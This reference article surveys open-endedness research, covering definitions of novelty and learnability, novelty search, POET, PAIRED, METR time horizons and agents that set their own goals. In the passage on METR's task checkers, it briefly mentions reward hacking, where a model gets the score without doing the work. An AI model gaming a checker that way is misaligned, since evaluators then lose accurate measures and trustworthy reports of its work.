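# Open-endedness research: AI agents that generate their own goals and curricula

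## What open-endedness research studies, and why it matters for judging AI agents

Open-endedness research is a field of computer science that tries to build systems that keep producing new tasks, environments, skills or designs without a person setting every one. Each should be learnable from what came before. A system is open-ended if it keeps producing things that are both new to an observer and learnable by that observer. This is a working definition; the field still has no rigorous one, according to *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026). The research matters for judging AI agents because most tests of agents use tasks that a person has set.

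An agent that has to fix a bug starts with a description of the bug, a copy of the code and a set of automatic tests, and it has finished when the tests pass. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) connected a similar coding assistant to a body on a simulated island with some high ground, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. They opened each session with the word "Begin", and the island had no score or winning state. Over thirty hours the agents climbed, stacked cubes, laid out patterns on the ground and ran small experiments on how high a thrown block goes. Anyone can check whether the bug-fixing agent succeeded, but it is hard to say what success would even be on the island unless the agent decides that for itself.

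### Some basic terms

Many of the field's agents learn by reinforcement learning. The agent acts, receives a reward (a number that scores the outcome) and adjusts its policy, the rule for choosing its next action from what it observes, to collect more reward in future. The designer usually decides what earns the reward. A curriculum is the sequence of tasks on which a learner trains. In *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023) describe the hard part as finding when to learn which task.

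A language-model agent uses a large language model, a network trained to predict text, to choose actions. The model writes a command, software called the harness runs it and adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes the next command. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) lists the harness's parts as tools, context management, memory and an execution sandbox, which is an isolated place to run code.

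Harnesses do more than they appear to. On the island, the harness prompted the agent to continue whenever it stopped and cleared its working context every hour, so only what the agent had written to files carried over. The model's parameters never changed during those thirty hours, so whatever the agents learned, they learned by keeping notes rather than by adjusting a policy to fit a reward.

### Where the research came from

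Open-endedness research has its oldest roots in artificial life, a field Christopher Langton named in 1986 that studies living systems through simulations, robots and chemistry. One of the field's central hopes, according to *TerraLingua* (2026), is a system that keeps generating new behaviour without cycling through a fixed set. Biological evolution seems to have achieved this, but most evolutionary algorithms settled at a disappointing fixed point or fell into repeating cycles, as Sigaud and colleagues recount. Researchers therefore began to ask under what conditions an evolving system keeps producing new forms, a property they called open-ended evolution.

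Picbreeder, which Kenneth Stanley created in 2007, is one of the field's best-known examples. Users chose pictures they liked, and the software bred the next generation from them. Stanley noticed that nearly every interesting picture descended from one that looked like something else. A car, for instance, came from what appeared to be a pair of alien eyes, which someone breeding for cars would have had no reason to keep. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) describes an attempt to rerun Picbreeder with AI models in place of the people. It contrasts ordinary machine learning, which looks for one best solution, with an open-ended process, which branches into an ever-growing family tree.

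A second line of research began in robotics around 2000. Juyang Weng and colleagues wanted machines that would develop as children do, learning tasks that the programmers didn't know about when they wrote the program. To drive such machines, Andrew Barto and others borrowed the idea of intrinsic motivation from psychology, where it means doing something because it is enjoyable in itself. They and their successors wrote algorithms that reward an agent for encountering novelty or surprise, or for growing more competent. In later work, agents also generate and pursue their own goals, and researchers now call such agents autotelic. Cloos and colleagues make the fair point that throughout this line of work, an engineered signal still defines what counts as progress, even though the behaviour may be free of any outside task.

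The third line of research comes from reinforcement learning in generated environments. Kevin Frans, in notes from a 2022 workshop on the subject, reduces it to a loop of solving a task, generating a new one, and repeating. Whole fields study how to solve tasks, but Frans thought there was still much to explore in how to generate them. An agent learns nothing from new tasks that are too similar to the old ones, and may be unable to solve tasks that are too different. POET, a 2019 algorithm, made many variations on a task the agent had solved and kept trying to solve them. DeepMind's XLand offered a large space of games in a simulated physical world. Interest grew quickly, and Sigaud and colleagues report that more than 200 machine-learning papers used the term "open-ended learning" in 2022.

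Sigaud and colleagues also observe that some researchers attribute open-endedness to the environment and others to the agent. This affects how much credit the agent should get. If a separate program invents the levels, the agent may only be good at handling whatever comes next, and it has not shown that it can choose its own goals.

### Time horizons and what a bounded task supplies

The most widely discussed measure of AI agents is the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, in human expert time, that an agent should complete with a given probability, usually 50%. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its staff first pay skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and record how long the successful attempts take. They then run an agent six times on each task and fit a curve to the results. If *t* is the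 human time for a task and *h* is the agent's 50% horizon, the curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h* the formula gives one half. Success reaches 80% at *t* = *h* · 4^(−1/β), so with β = 1 the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% one.

Performance is less even than the curve suggests. METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold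 increases.

Still, the 50% horizon has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, according to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026). METR published an update in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), after which press reports put the latest models' horizon at about a human working week.

The horizon measures how difficult a task is, and METR explicitly rejects reading it as a week of independent work. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. We can't infer the island agents' time horizon from their thirty-hour run, or use a long horizon to predict what a model would do on the island.

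The reason lies in how METR builds its tasks. They come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR designs them to be self-contained and well specified, with success criteria that a program can check. So each task hands the agent three things:

- **The goal.** The instructions state what the agent has to produce.
- **The means.** The files and tools are in place, and METR's staff choose a suitable harness, and adjust it where needed, on a small set of practice tasks beforehand.
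- **The checker.** A program scores the result. People then review suspicious runs for reward hacking, in which a model gets the score without doing the work.

The measurement needs a fixed goal and a reliable score. Without them, there would be no curve to fit, and the human testers would have no definite target. But this also means the number only covers tasks that have both.

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR makes an informal comparison that suggests how much agents gain from an exact specification. In February 2026, the estimated time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 on METR's tasks was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. On some extremely well-specified jobs, such as writing a C compiler, Cotra judged that agents already seemed to have a horizon above a hundred hours. Part of the difference may come from how easily large software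 projects split into pieces. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* describes the same pattern more broadly. Agents have spread from programming to office work and graphical interfaces where developers could set up inexpensive, repeatable environments with clear checks, and they lag where those conditions are weaker.

### The sceptical argument

These observations feed an argument against reading general autonomy off benchmark scores:

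1. Task suites supply the goal, the means and the checker.
2. General autonomy requires an agent to supply these for itself.
3. Current methods do not produce agents that can.

The first two premises together imply that a high score on a task suite is weak evidence of general autonomy, however long the tasks are. The conclusion that today's agents lack general autonomy also requires the third premise. Different people defend different premises, so it would be unfair to attribute the whole argument to any one of them.

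The first premise is mostly agreed on. METR grants that its tasks are much "cleaner" than most paid work, and reports that agents did worse on messier tasks and a good deal worse when people judged the output as a whole. Ramez Naam (2026) argues more forcefully in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that a benchmark that has to mark each attempt mechanically as a success or a failure will favour cut-and-dried tasks. But the premise needs qualifying, because although METR's suite supplies the final goal, the agent finds many of the intermediate ones. A typical multi-hour task resembles debugging a complex system in which every fix exposes a new problem that nobody listed in advance.

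Premise 2 depends heavily on the definition of autonomy. The astrophysicist Adam Frank (2026), in *Does AI Have The Wrong Logic For Life?*, takes the strong view that autonomous agents make their own goals and meaning, as every living thing does. Engineers tend to use a more modest definition. *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) defines autonomy as the share of decisions an agent makes without a person. A human principal still sets the goal, so an agent could score very highly on this definition without ever setting a goal of its own.

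Even under the modest definition, though, the agent still has to judge when its task is complete. *Forage V2* (2026) deals with requests such as "collect all products in this category", where the person states the goal but cannot say what a complete answer contains. In earlier experiments on two document collections, a single agent reported that it had found everything when it had found 15.9% of what was there. The agent did not need to set its own goals for this job, but it misjudged when it was finished.

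The clearest support for premise 3 comes from the philosopher Nicholas Shea (2026), who holds in *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own* that AI agents currently act for purposes imposed from outside. Shea sees "tiny hints" of change and thinks AI could go further down that path. Because this claim is about where purposes come from, it could be true even of an agent that was excellent at inventing goals, so it supports only a version of the premise. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* adds the more practical point that building credibly open-ended artificial systems remains an unsolved problem.

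The opposing view is that open-endedness research is already supplying the missing part, and the island experiment is good evidence for it. The agents invented their own activities and learned useful skills from them. When the experimenters later asked agents to get as many objects as possible onto the island's highest point, those with thirty hours of experience averaged 10.3 objects, compared with 3.5 for newcomers.

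According to *Read and Ignore* (2026), language-model agents in open-ended worlds always receive a goal or an intrinsic reward, but Cloos and colleagues gave theirs neither. In the main runs, they did give the agents a file describing them as curious, easily bored and interested in exploring and learning. The file probably isn't a goal, since it names no activity and sets no standard of success. But it does give the agents some direction, and the experimenters evidently thought so too, since they ran five further agents without it.

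### Five abilities, and who supplies them

Disputes of this kind are hard to settle when "self-direction" is treated as a single thing that an agent has or lacks. The rest of this reference uses its own yardstick rather than a published test. It divides self-direction into five abilities and, for each experiment, identifies whether the agent or its designers supplied each one.

The first skill is proposing goals that nobody has set, which is different from working out what a person wants but has not spelled out. The second is ordering goals so that early ones prepare for later ones. The third is judging success without an outside checker, and the fourth is keeping what was learned and using it again. The fifth is deciding what is worth doing. It differs from the first because even a random generator can propose goals endlessly, though nearly all of them are pointless.

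Applied to the two agents from the beginning, the yardstick gives roughly this:

| Ability | Bug-fixing agent | Island agent of Cloos and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Propose goals | Designer, through the bug report | Agent |
| Order them | Agent, for the steps within the task | Agent |
| Judge success | Designer, through the tests | Agent |
| Keep and reuse what was learned | Depends on the harness | Agent writes the notes; designers provide the memory files |
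| Decide what is worth doing | Designer | Agent, with a push towards curiosity from the designers |

The last row is the hardest to fill in because designers can influence an agent's taste through a prompt, a reward formula or the model's training data, and the influence of training data is difficult to see from outside. Cloos and colleagues argue that replaying memorised examples cannot fully explain what their agents did, because the island was new and the agents' notes improved their later performance. This is a good argument about the agents' skills, but it does not explain why one agent, alone with some cubes and a rock, chose to set up ten of the cubes as pins and bowl.

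## Definitions of open-endedness and the arguments that general agents need it

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues at Google DeepMind formalized the working definition of open-endedness in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024). They wanted a definition precise enough to decide which existing systems qualify as open-ended.

### Novelty and learnability in symbols

Suppose a system produces a sequence of artifacts, which could be pictures, scientific papers or strategies for a game. An observer who has seen the artifacts up to time *t* tries to predict the one that will arrive at a later time *T*. Write ℓ(*t*, *T*) for the error of that prediction and E for the average over chance. The system shows novelty if

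for every *t* and every *T* > *t*, there is some *T′* > *T* with E[ℓ(*t*, *T′*)] > E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)]

In other words, if the observer stopped learning at time *t*, there would always be something harder to predict further ahead. The system is learnable if

for every *T* and every *t* < *t′* < *T*, E[ℓ(*t′*, *T*)] < E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)]

so seeing more of the sequence always makes a given later artifact easier to predict. A system is open-ended for that observer if both conditions hold.

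In their definition, Hughes and colleagues let the observer decide whether the artifacts are interesting. The observer chooses how to measure the error, and so which features of an artifact matter, but has to choose before seeing the system. Otherwise an observer could ignore the artifacts, make up better ones, and credit the system with them.

### Noise, Go, language models and science

A television showing random noise fails the test because it lacks novelty: later frames are never harder to predict than earlier ones. If someone keeps switching it to an arbitrary new kind of noise, there is novelty but no learnability, because the earlier kinds don't help predict the next. The example matters in practice because agents that seek out whatever they predict badly can get stuck on sources of randomness.

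AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, is open-ended by this definition. Its artifacts are the successive strategies it produced as it trained by playing against itself. Expert players found its moves surprising and improved by studying them. But AlphaGo never chose a goal, since its designers supplied the rules, the aim of winning and the way to tell who had won.

Hughes and colleagues argue that a trained language model that no longer changes doesn't meet their definition of open-endedness. It learned from a fixed body of data, so an observer who can model that data will eventually find nothing new in its output. People may not notice, because nobody can remember that much text. Hughes and colleagues admit that the argument weakens once the model's input can vary, since a model could in principle keep recombining ideas in its context if something outside it checked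 the results. The note-keeping island agents illustrate why a conclusion about the model alone doesn't establish what it can do with a harness.

Hughes and colleagues use human science as an example, imagining a research student who reads another laboratory's papers. A student who knows only Newton's mechanics would find Maxwell's equations hard to predict and quantum mechanics harder still, but each paper helps the student predict later ones. Strictly, learnability requires the prediction error to fall every time, so a single misleading paper would violate the condition. Hughes and colleagues suggest a looser version in which the error only has to be unlikely to rise.

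### Open-ended learning with goals

Sigaud and colleagues start from a weaker condition. An observer considers a process open-ended if, after any time *t*, it eventually generates something new to that observer. The number of distinct things it generates therefore has no upper limit. For agents that receive a goal as part of their input and earn a reward that depends on it, they call the learning problem open-ended if the goals come from an open-ended process.

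Some dull processes meet Sigaud and colleagues' definition. For example, an agent will never run out of new goals if it has to count to one, then two, then three, or travel at ever higher speeds that approach its maximum. Counting would fail Hughes and colleagues' test, since anyone who has spotted the pattern can predict the rest. To exclude such cases, Sigaud and colleagues propose requiring either a more demanding observer or a process that generates new kinds of goals, not just new goals of the same kind. They also concede that their definition doesn't require the agent to get better at anything.

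Sigaud and colleagues' framework specifies where goals come from, which Hughes and colleagues' definition leaves out. Goals can come from outside the agent or from the agent itself, in which case it is autotelic. An agent can also be "teachable", meaning that other agents can influence the goals it generates. Sigaud and colleagues point out that an agent might generate its own goals and still draw forever on the same limited set. An agent that endlessly picks among ten activities, for example, chooses its own goals but is not open-ended. Nor does open-endedness require an agent to choose its goals, since AlphaGo is open-ended and does not.

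### How much depends on the observer and the time span

Both definitions are relative to an observer, and the choice of observer can change whether a system counts as open-ended. Someone who already knew perfect play would find nothing new in a Go program's strategies. An average player would be surprised by them at first, but would eventually stop learning from them because they had become too strange. Once researchers choose an observer, they can measure open-endedness, for instance by testing how well people predict the system's next artifact.

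Taken literally, both definitions also require a system to run forever. Hughes and colleagues allow a system to be open-ended up to some limit, which they call a time horizon (unrelated to METR's measure of the same name). Their example is AdA, a DeepMind agent that trained on a space of 25 billion possible tasks. Its novelty began to level off after about a month of training, so they count it as open-ended for that long.

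Sigaud and colleagues suggest plotting how many new goals an agent has found over time. The agent is open-ended if the curve keeps rising, even very slowly, rather than approaching a ceiling, though the two curves can look much the same in a short run. The other approach they discuss, from Cartoni and Baldassarre in 2018, gives an agent a long period without guidance and then tests it on tasks from the same environment. The island experimenters did something similar when they asked experienced agents to pile up objects. This measures what an agent learned during the unguided period, but Sigaud and colleagues are right that it doesn't show whether the agent would have kept finding new things to do.

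It is also difficult to decide what to count. *TerraLingua* observes that most definitions make researchers specify this in advance, but an open-ended system may produce kinds of novelty that nobody thought to track. According to *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (2025), Wolfgang Banzhaf and colleagues grade novelty by how much of the researcher's description of the system has to change. Variation fits the existing model, innovation changes the model, and transformation changes the concepts behind it. They count a system as open-ended only if it keeps producing innovation and transformation. Bowling with cubes, for example, is variation if the observer's model tracks the positions of objects, but perhaps innovation if the model is a list of activities.

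### A definition based on useful information

In *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, Zhu and Van Roy object that an agent could go on producing novel and learnable behaviour without improving. They replace the observer with a reward, and ask how much an agent must know about its environment to earn a given amount of it. If θ stands for the unknown facts about the environment and *A* for the agent's action, then the "bit-equivalent" of an average reward ρ is

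B(ρ) = the smallest possible I(θ; *A*) for which the average reward is at least ρ

where I(θ; *A*), the mutual information, measures how closely the choice of action tracks the unknown facts. An environment is open-ended if some agent can earn rewards whose bit-equivalent keeps growing in proportion to time.

This rules out any environment with a finite set of actions, because choosing one of *N* actions takes at most log₂ *N* bits of information. An agent might learn an action's reward to infinitely many decimal places, but most of that knowledge would not help it choose.

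Zhu and Van Roy's example of an open-ended environment amounts to an endless row of switches. Each switch changes the reward by an unknown amount, −1 on average, and the agent can turn on any finite number of them. Most switches lower the reward, but there are always more that raise it. A standard algorithm that tries uncertain options turns on far too many at once, and its expected reward falls without limit as the row gets longer. An algorithm that considers only a fixed number of switches eventually stops improving, so the agent needs to consider gradually more of them.

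However, the designers have to supply both the reward and the schedule for doing this, so they are the ones ordering the goals, which is one of the five abilities the agent should have. The definition also applies only to simple repeated choices that leave the environment unchanged, so it doesn't cover an agent that builds on its earlier work.

### The case against fixed objectives

One way to build an open-ended system is to give it no objective. The idea comes from research on evolutionary algorithms, which keep a population of candidate solutions, score each one and breed the next generation from the high scorers with small random changes. The score usually measures how close a candidate comes to an objective. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) argue that such scores often lead the search into dead ends, and they call these objectives deceptive. Their example is the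 woven finger trap, which tightens when you pull. You have to push your fingers together to get free, so a score that rewarded moving them apart would penalise the necessary first move.

That push is a stepping stone, an intermediate result that leads to the objective without resembling it. Designers who know the stepping stones can arrange them into a curriculum, but Lehman and Stanley think this gets harder as objectives become more ambitious. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, published the same year, supports this with evidence from Picbreeder. When researchers set pictures that users had already bred as targets, the same software could not effectively breed them again. This is better evidence than the story of the car and the alien eyes, because the pictures were certainly reachable and only the target had changed.

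Their alternative, novelty search, works like this:

1. The designers choose how to describe a candidate's behaviour. For a robot in a maze, they used the place where it stops.
2. The algorithm runs each candidate and records its behaviour *x*.
3. It scores *x* by the average distance to its *k* nearest neighbours, μ₁ to μₖ, among the current population and an archive of past behaviours: ρ(*x*) = (1/*k*) Σ dist(*x*, μᵢ).
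4. If the score exceeds a threshold, the behaviour joins the archive, so that the search has less reason to return to it later.
5. The highest scorers breed, and the cycle repeats. The algorithm checks whether anyone has reached the goal only to know when to stop.

Lehman and Stanley compared novelty search with ordinary selection, which favoured robots that finished closer to the goal of a maze, and with random selection. A small neural network steered each robot using distance sensors and a rough compass that pointed towards the goal. The hard maze had dead ends near the goal, and robots had to move away from the goal before they could reach it. In a later test, Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls so that robots could leave the maze.

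| What selection favoured | Medium maze solved | Hard maze solved | Hard maze without two outer walls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 of 40 runs | 39 of 40 | 5 of 100 |
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 2 of 100 |
| Nothing (random) | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 | Not tested |

In the hard maze, rewarding closeness to the goal did no better than choosing at random. Novelty search also had an advantage outside mazes. Simulated two-legged robots evolved with it walked 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 metres for those selected for distance.

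Still, Lehman and Stanley helped novelty search more than the phrase "without objectives" suggests. The algorithm did not reward getting closer to the goal, but they described behaviour by final position. Since the goal was a position, a search that kept finding new places to stop was bound to come across it eventually. When they instead described behaviour only by its distance from the goal, novelty search solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs.

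### Keeping novelty from wandering

The maze test with missing walls illustrates the main objection to novelty search. A robot that leaves the maze can always stop somewhere new without learning anything about walls. Any agent that looks only for novelty in a large world has the same problem, because most new things there are useless.

Novelty search also has trouble with distant goals when the walls are intact. In *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley generated 360 random mazes and found that novelty search solved more of them than the other methods did. But every method did worse as the mazes became more complex, and no method was reliable on many of the mazes whose shortest route exceeded 80 steps. Lehman and Stanley accept that some specific goals may be out of reach from a random start, whatever the search rewards, so it makes more sense to collect whatever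 a search finds than to expect novelty search to produce a particular result.

One reply to the objection is to require candidates to pass a basic test before their novelty counts. Lehman and Stanley proposed such "minimal criteria" in *Revising The Evolutionary Computation Abstraction*, arguing that every successful organism has to survive and reproduce but can do so in many ways. The criterion can be quite different from the one organisms on Earth must meet. *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution* (Soros, Cheney and Stanley, 2016) describes a simulated world, Chromaria, where a creature reproduces if it plants itself somewhere that matches its own colours.

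The criterion can also change as the system develops. Brant and Stanley (2017), in *Minimal Criterion Coevolution*, evolved mazes and robots together. A robot could reproduce only if it solved at least one maze, and a maze could reproduce only if at least one robot solved it. A single run produced a wide range of mazes, along with robots that could solve them. The search therefore had a changing standard and no final target, although people still wrote the rule for reproduction.

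Another reply brings back a measure of quality but applies it locally. *Quality Diversity* (2016) describes algorithms that divide the space of behaviours into niches and look for the best candidate in each. In MAP-Elites, for example, the designers pick a few features of behaviour and divide them into a grid. A new candidate competes only with the current occupant of its cell, and the winner stays in the archive. A slow but unusual way of walking can therefore survive even if candidates in other cells walk faster. Researchers have used such archives to give a robot alternative gaits to use when it is damaged.

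This solves much of the practical problem, because the search keeps stepping stones while discarding poor versions of them. But the designers decide what quality means and which differences matter. A fixed grid also has a finite number of cells, and once they are full, the algorithm can improve its solutions but can't discover a new kind of behaviour, so it falls short of the definitions above. Later researchers tried to overcome this limit by asking language models which new tasks seemed interesting.

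### Clune's proposal to automate the whole process

Jeff Clune, a computer scientist who worked on several of these algorithms, applied the same distrust of hand design to AI research itself. In a 2019 paper, Clune proposed AI-generating algorithms, which would produce general AI by learning three things together: the architecture of the network, the method by which it learns, and the environments in which it trains. Clune presented POET as an early step towards automating the environments. The argument runs roughly as follows:

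1. Evolution produced general intelligence without a designer, so an automatic process can do it.
2. In machine learning, components that people design by hand tend to lose out to learned ones once there is enough computing power and data.
3. Building general AI by hand would mean discovering a large number of components and then making them all work together, which could take a very long time.
4. An algorithm that learns the components and their training environments may therefore get there sooner.

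The first premise establishes that the process is possible, but evolution had a whole planet and billions of years. Clune recognised that the process would need enormous computing power and hoped that researchers could find shortcuts. The second premise has often held. Image recognition, for example, improved greatly when networks began to learn visual features that engineers had previously written by hand. This trend isn't guaranteed to continue, though, and learning may take longer to replace hand design for environments than for architectures because someone still has to specify what makes an environment good.

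The third premise has held up less well. Language models became broadly capable through a fairly simple human-designed architecture and a great deal of human-written text. Their development didn't require the laborious assembly of parts that Clune worried about, but it wasn't the automatic process Clune recommended either. By 2022 Clune was arguing that AI would advance further by building on giant human datasets, a view Hughes and colleagues share. Researchers have since combined language models with the automatic approach. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, a language model rewrites the code of the agent it runs in.

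Hughes and colleagues observe that an AI-generating algorithm need not be open-ended. If its objective were to pass a Turing test, it could stop once it had passed. Clune's argument therefore supports automating the design of AI, but it supports endless invention only if general intelligence needs an endless supply of new environments.

### Learning from experience

Hughes and colleagues argue more directly for open-endedness. A superhuman intelligence would by definition do many things that no person can, so it would need knowledge that isn't in human data. To keep getting such knowledge, it would have to form ideas, test them against evidence and build on the results. They consider it unlikely that anyone could collect suitable data in advance, partly because people seldom record how inventions and ideas develop. Their argument is about superhuman intelligence, so it does not show that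 a general agent has to be open-ended if it only matches people across most kinds of work.

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, reached a similar view in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They argue that imitating people can take an agent to human competence but not far beyond it, and that the best human data is running out. An agent that learns from its own actions produces new data as it improves. Silver and Sutton want agents to learn over long periods and to receive rewards based on the measurable effects of their actions in the world, because a person who judges an action in advance may reject a good idea they don't understand.

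This is a strong argument for letting agents learn from consequences, but they can do that without choosing their own goals. In one of Silver and Sutton's examples, the user supplies the goal of getting fitter, and the system builds a reward from measurements such as heart rate, sleep and steps. AlphaGo surpassed human play by learning from experience with a fixed goal.

### Why imitation and assigned tasks might be enough

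The strongest contrary view is that general agents don't need open-endedness, because a model can learn from human text first and then practise on tasks that people assign and programs check. On this view, practice takes the model beyond imitation, so human data no longer limits it. Human text also contains many examples of people choosing problems, making plans and explaining why something is worth doing, and a model might learn these habits from it. Even if it doesn't, people can keep assigning the tasks.

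Progress since 2024 fits this view fairly well. Hughes and colleagues predicted that improvement from passive data and scale alone would soon level off. That prediction has not been cleanly tested, because developers have since added extensive training on assigned tasks. Passive data, scale and this training together have kept the time horizons that METR measures growing, without agents having to invent their own goals.

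The weak point is the supply of tasks. A person or program has to keep writing tasks of the right difficulty, and much valuable work can't be checked automatically. If a program writes the tasks, the training method draws on open-endedness research, even though the agent solving the tasks doesn't choose them. The main disagreement is over whether skill at assigned tasks carries over to situations where nobody has assigned one.

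### Goal generation and goal inference

Such situations come in two easily confused forms, goal inference and goal generation. In goal inference, an agent works out a goal that someone has but did not state. For example, if a colleague renames the first three of eight files in a consistent style and then leaves for lunch, an agent that renames the other five has inferred the colleague's goal. In goal generation, an agent comes up with a goal that nobody had given it or wanted it to pursue, as the island agent did when it went bowling.

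The colleague can say that the agent guessed wrong, but no one can say that about the bowling, though they might find it pointless. Researchers can therefore score goal inference against a hidden answer, but for goal generation they have to judge either the goal itself or what the agent learned by pursuing it. An agent might also be excellent at one and poor at the other, since an assistant could infer every wish its user had and still do nothing when the user had none.

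## Experiments in which an algorithm generates the training environments

To keep learning, an agent needs new tasks. Since 2019, researchers have built programs that supply them by generating the worlds, or levels, in which the agent trains. The agent's result on one level affects which level it gets next. The agent never picks a goal, so these programs mainly automate the ordering of tasks. The older experiments trained small neural networks from scratch and are now outdated, but systems from 2026 still use their methods for choosing levels.

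### POET's obstacle courses

*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) uses a simulated two-legged walker that crosses an obstacle course from left to right. A small network controls the walker's four joints, using ten distance sensors and readings of the walker's posture. The walker earns points for moving forward and loses 100 if it falls. A short list of numbers describes each course, including the height of the stumps, the width of the gaps and the roughness of the ground. A walker solves a course by reaching the end with at least 230 points.

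POET begins with flat ground and an untrained walker. It then builds up a collection of courses, each with its own walker, by repeating four steps:

1. If a walker scores 200 or more, POET can copy its course with small random changes, such as slightly higher stumps.
2. It tries a walker on each new course and throws the course away if the score is below 50 (too hard) or above 300 (too easy). Among the rest, it favours those least like the courses it has already had.
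3. Every walker trains on its own course. The training method tries many slightly altered copies of the network and shifts the network towards the ones that scored well.
4. From time to time, POET tries out the other walkers on each course. If one of them beats the current walker, either immediately or after a single training step, a copy of it takes over.

Once the collection is full, the oldest courses make way for new ones.

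The last step, transferring walkers between courses, mattered a great deal. In one run, a walker on flat ground learned to shuffle along in a crouch. POET copied it to a new course with small stumps, where it kept tripping but learned over several hundred rounds to stand up and jump. POET then moved the standing walker back to the flat course, where it eventually scored 349. The crouching walker reached only 309 with the same amount of training. Standing was better on flat ground too, but the walker had not discovered this by training there alone. When Wang and colleagues ran POET three more times without transfers, it solved no courses in the hardest of their three difficulty classes.

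Wang and colleagues also tested whether ordinary training could solve the courses POET had generated. On three of them, they trained new walkers from scratch with the same method, five times each. The best scores were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6, far below the 230 needed. These walkers had learned to stop in front of obstacles, since standing still avoids the penalty for falling. They then tried a simple curriculum that started on flat ground and gradually raised the obstacles towards the target course. This often worked for the easiest class of courses but not for the two harder classes.

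This is good evidence that a branching search can find solutions that training directly toward a target misses. It is weaker evidence that POET is better at solving hard problems in general, because every target was a course POET had already solved. POET can't be directed at a particular course, and if someone had chosen the hard courses in advance, it might not have solved many of them. The comparison also favours POET somewhat because the step-by-step curriculum got only as much computation as the line of ancestors that led to POET's solution. That amount excludes the computation POET used on branches that didn't contribute to the solution.

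### What Enhanced POET added

POET described each course with a few numbers, which can represent only a few kinds of obstacle, so it eventually ran out of new courses. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) replaced the numbers with a small neural network that computes the height of the ground at every point. The network can grow, so in principle it can produce any landscape.

But the richer landscapes made it harder to tell which courses were new. POET had compared courses by numbers such as stump height and gap width, which the new landscapes didn't have. The solution was to run all past and present walkers on each course and rank them. Two courses count as different if the walkers rank differently on them. For example, a walker that holds one leg in the air wastes energy and comes last on flat ground, but may come first among high stumps. This addresses the complaint that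 designers of such searches have to decide in advance which differences matter. On the original kind of course, however, the ranking method needed about 82% more computation than the original method to get equally varied and difficult results.

Enhanced POET also included a measure of whether the process was still producing anything new. It counts the courses that were neither too easy nor too hard for all the walkers so far, and that some walker later solved. The original POET's count levelled off after about 20,000 rounds. Enhanced POET's count was still rising at 60,000 rounds, which took about 12 days on 750 processor cores.

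Wang and colleagues expected even this curve to flatten eventually, when there was no new terrain left that the walker's body could physically cross. In the terms Hughes and colleagues later introduced, Enhanced POET was open-ended up to a limit, which came from the world its designers had chosen.

### Choosing levels by regret

POET's thresholds of 50 and 300 points make sense only for this walker. A more general way to find levels that are hard but possible is to use regret, the gap between the best achievable score on a level and the agent's score. Regret is zero on an impossible level, because no agent could have done better, and close to zero on an easy one, because the agent already scores near the best achievable.

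In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) used an algorithm to generate mazes. The designers specify what can vary, such as the positions of the walls, and the algorithm picks the settings. Two simpler approaches had failed. Placing walls at random seldom produces anything like a maze, and a program that minimizes the agent's score just walls off the goal.

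The best achievable score is usually unknown, so their method, PAIRED, estimates it with a second agent. An adversary builds a level θ. Two agents then play it: the protagonist, which is the one the researchers want to train, and the antagonist. If *U*(θ) is an agent's score on the level, the estimated regret is

regret(θ) = *U*_antagonist(θ) − *U*_protagonist(θ)

The adversary and the antagonist train to make this number larger, and the protagonist trains to make it smaller. If the antagonist reaches the goal for 0.8 points and the protagonist gets lost and scores zero, the adversary earns 0.8. If the adversary had walled off the goal, both agents would have scored zero and the adversary would have earned nothing.

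When faster solutions earn more points, the adversary does best by building the easiest level that the protagonist still fails, because the antagonist scores highest there. Once the protagonist masters that level, the adversary has to build a harder one, which creates a curriculum.

Dennis and colleagues proved that if the three learners reach an equilibrium, in which the protagonist can't improve by changing its policy and the other two can't improve by changing theirs together, the protagonist has the lowest possible worst-case regret. If success and failure are also clearly distinct, and some policy solves every level that can be solved, the protagonist will too. But three learners that keep reacting to one another may never reach an equilibrium.

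PAIRED improved results on two difficult human-designed mazes, but its protagonists still failed most attempts. They succeeded in 40% of attempts on one maze and 18% on the other, compared with 10% and 0% for agents trained against a purely hostile adversary. Agents trained on random levels never solved either maze.

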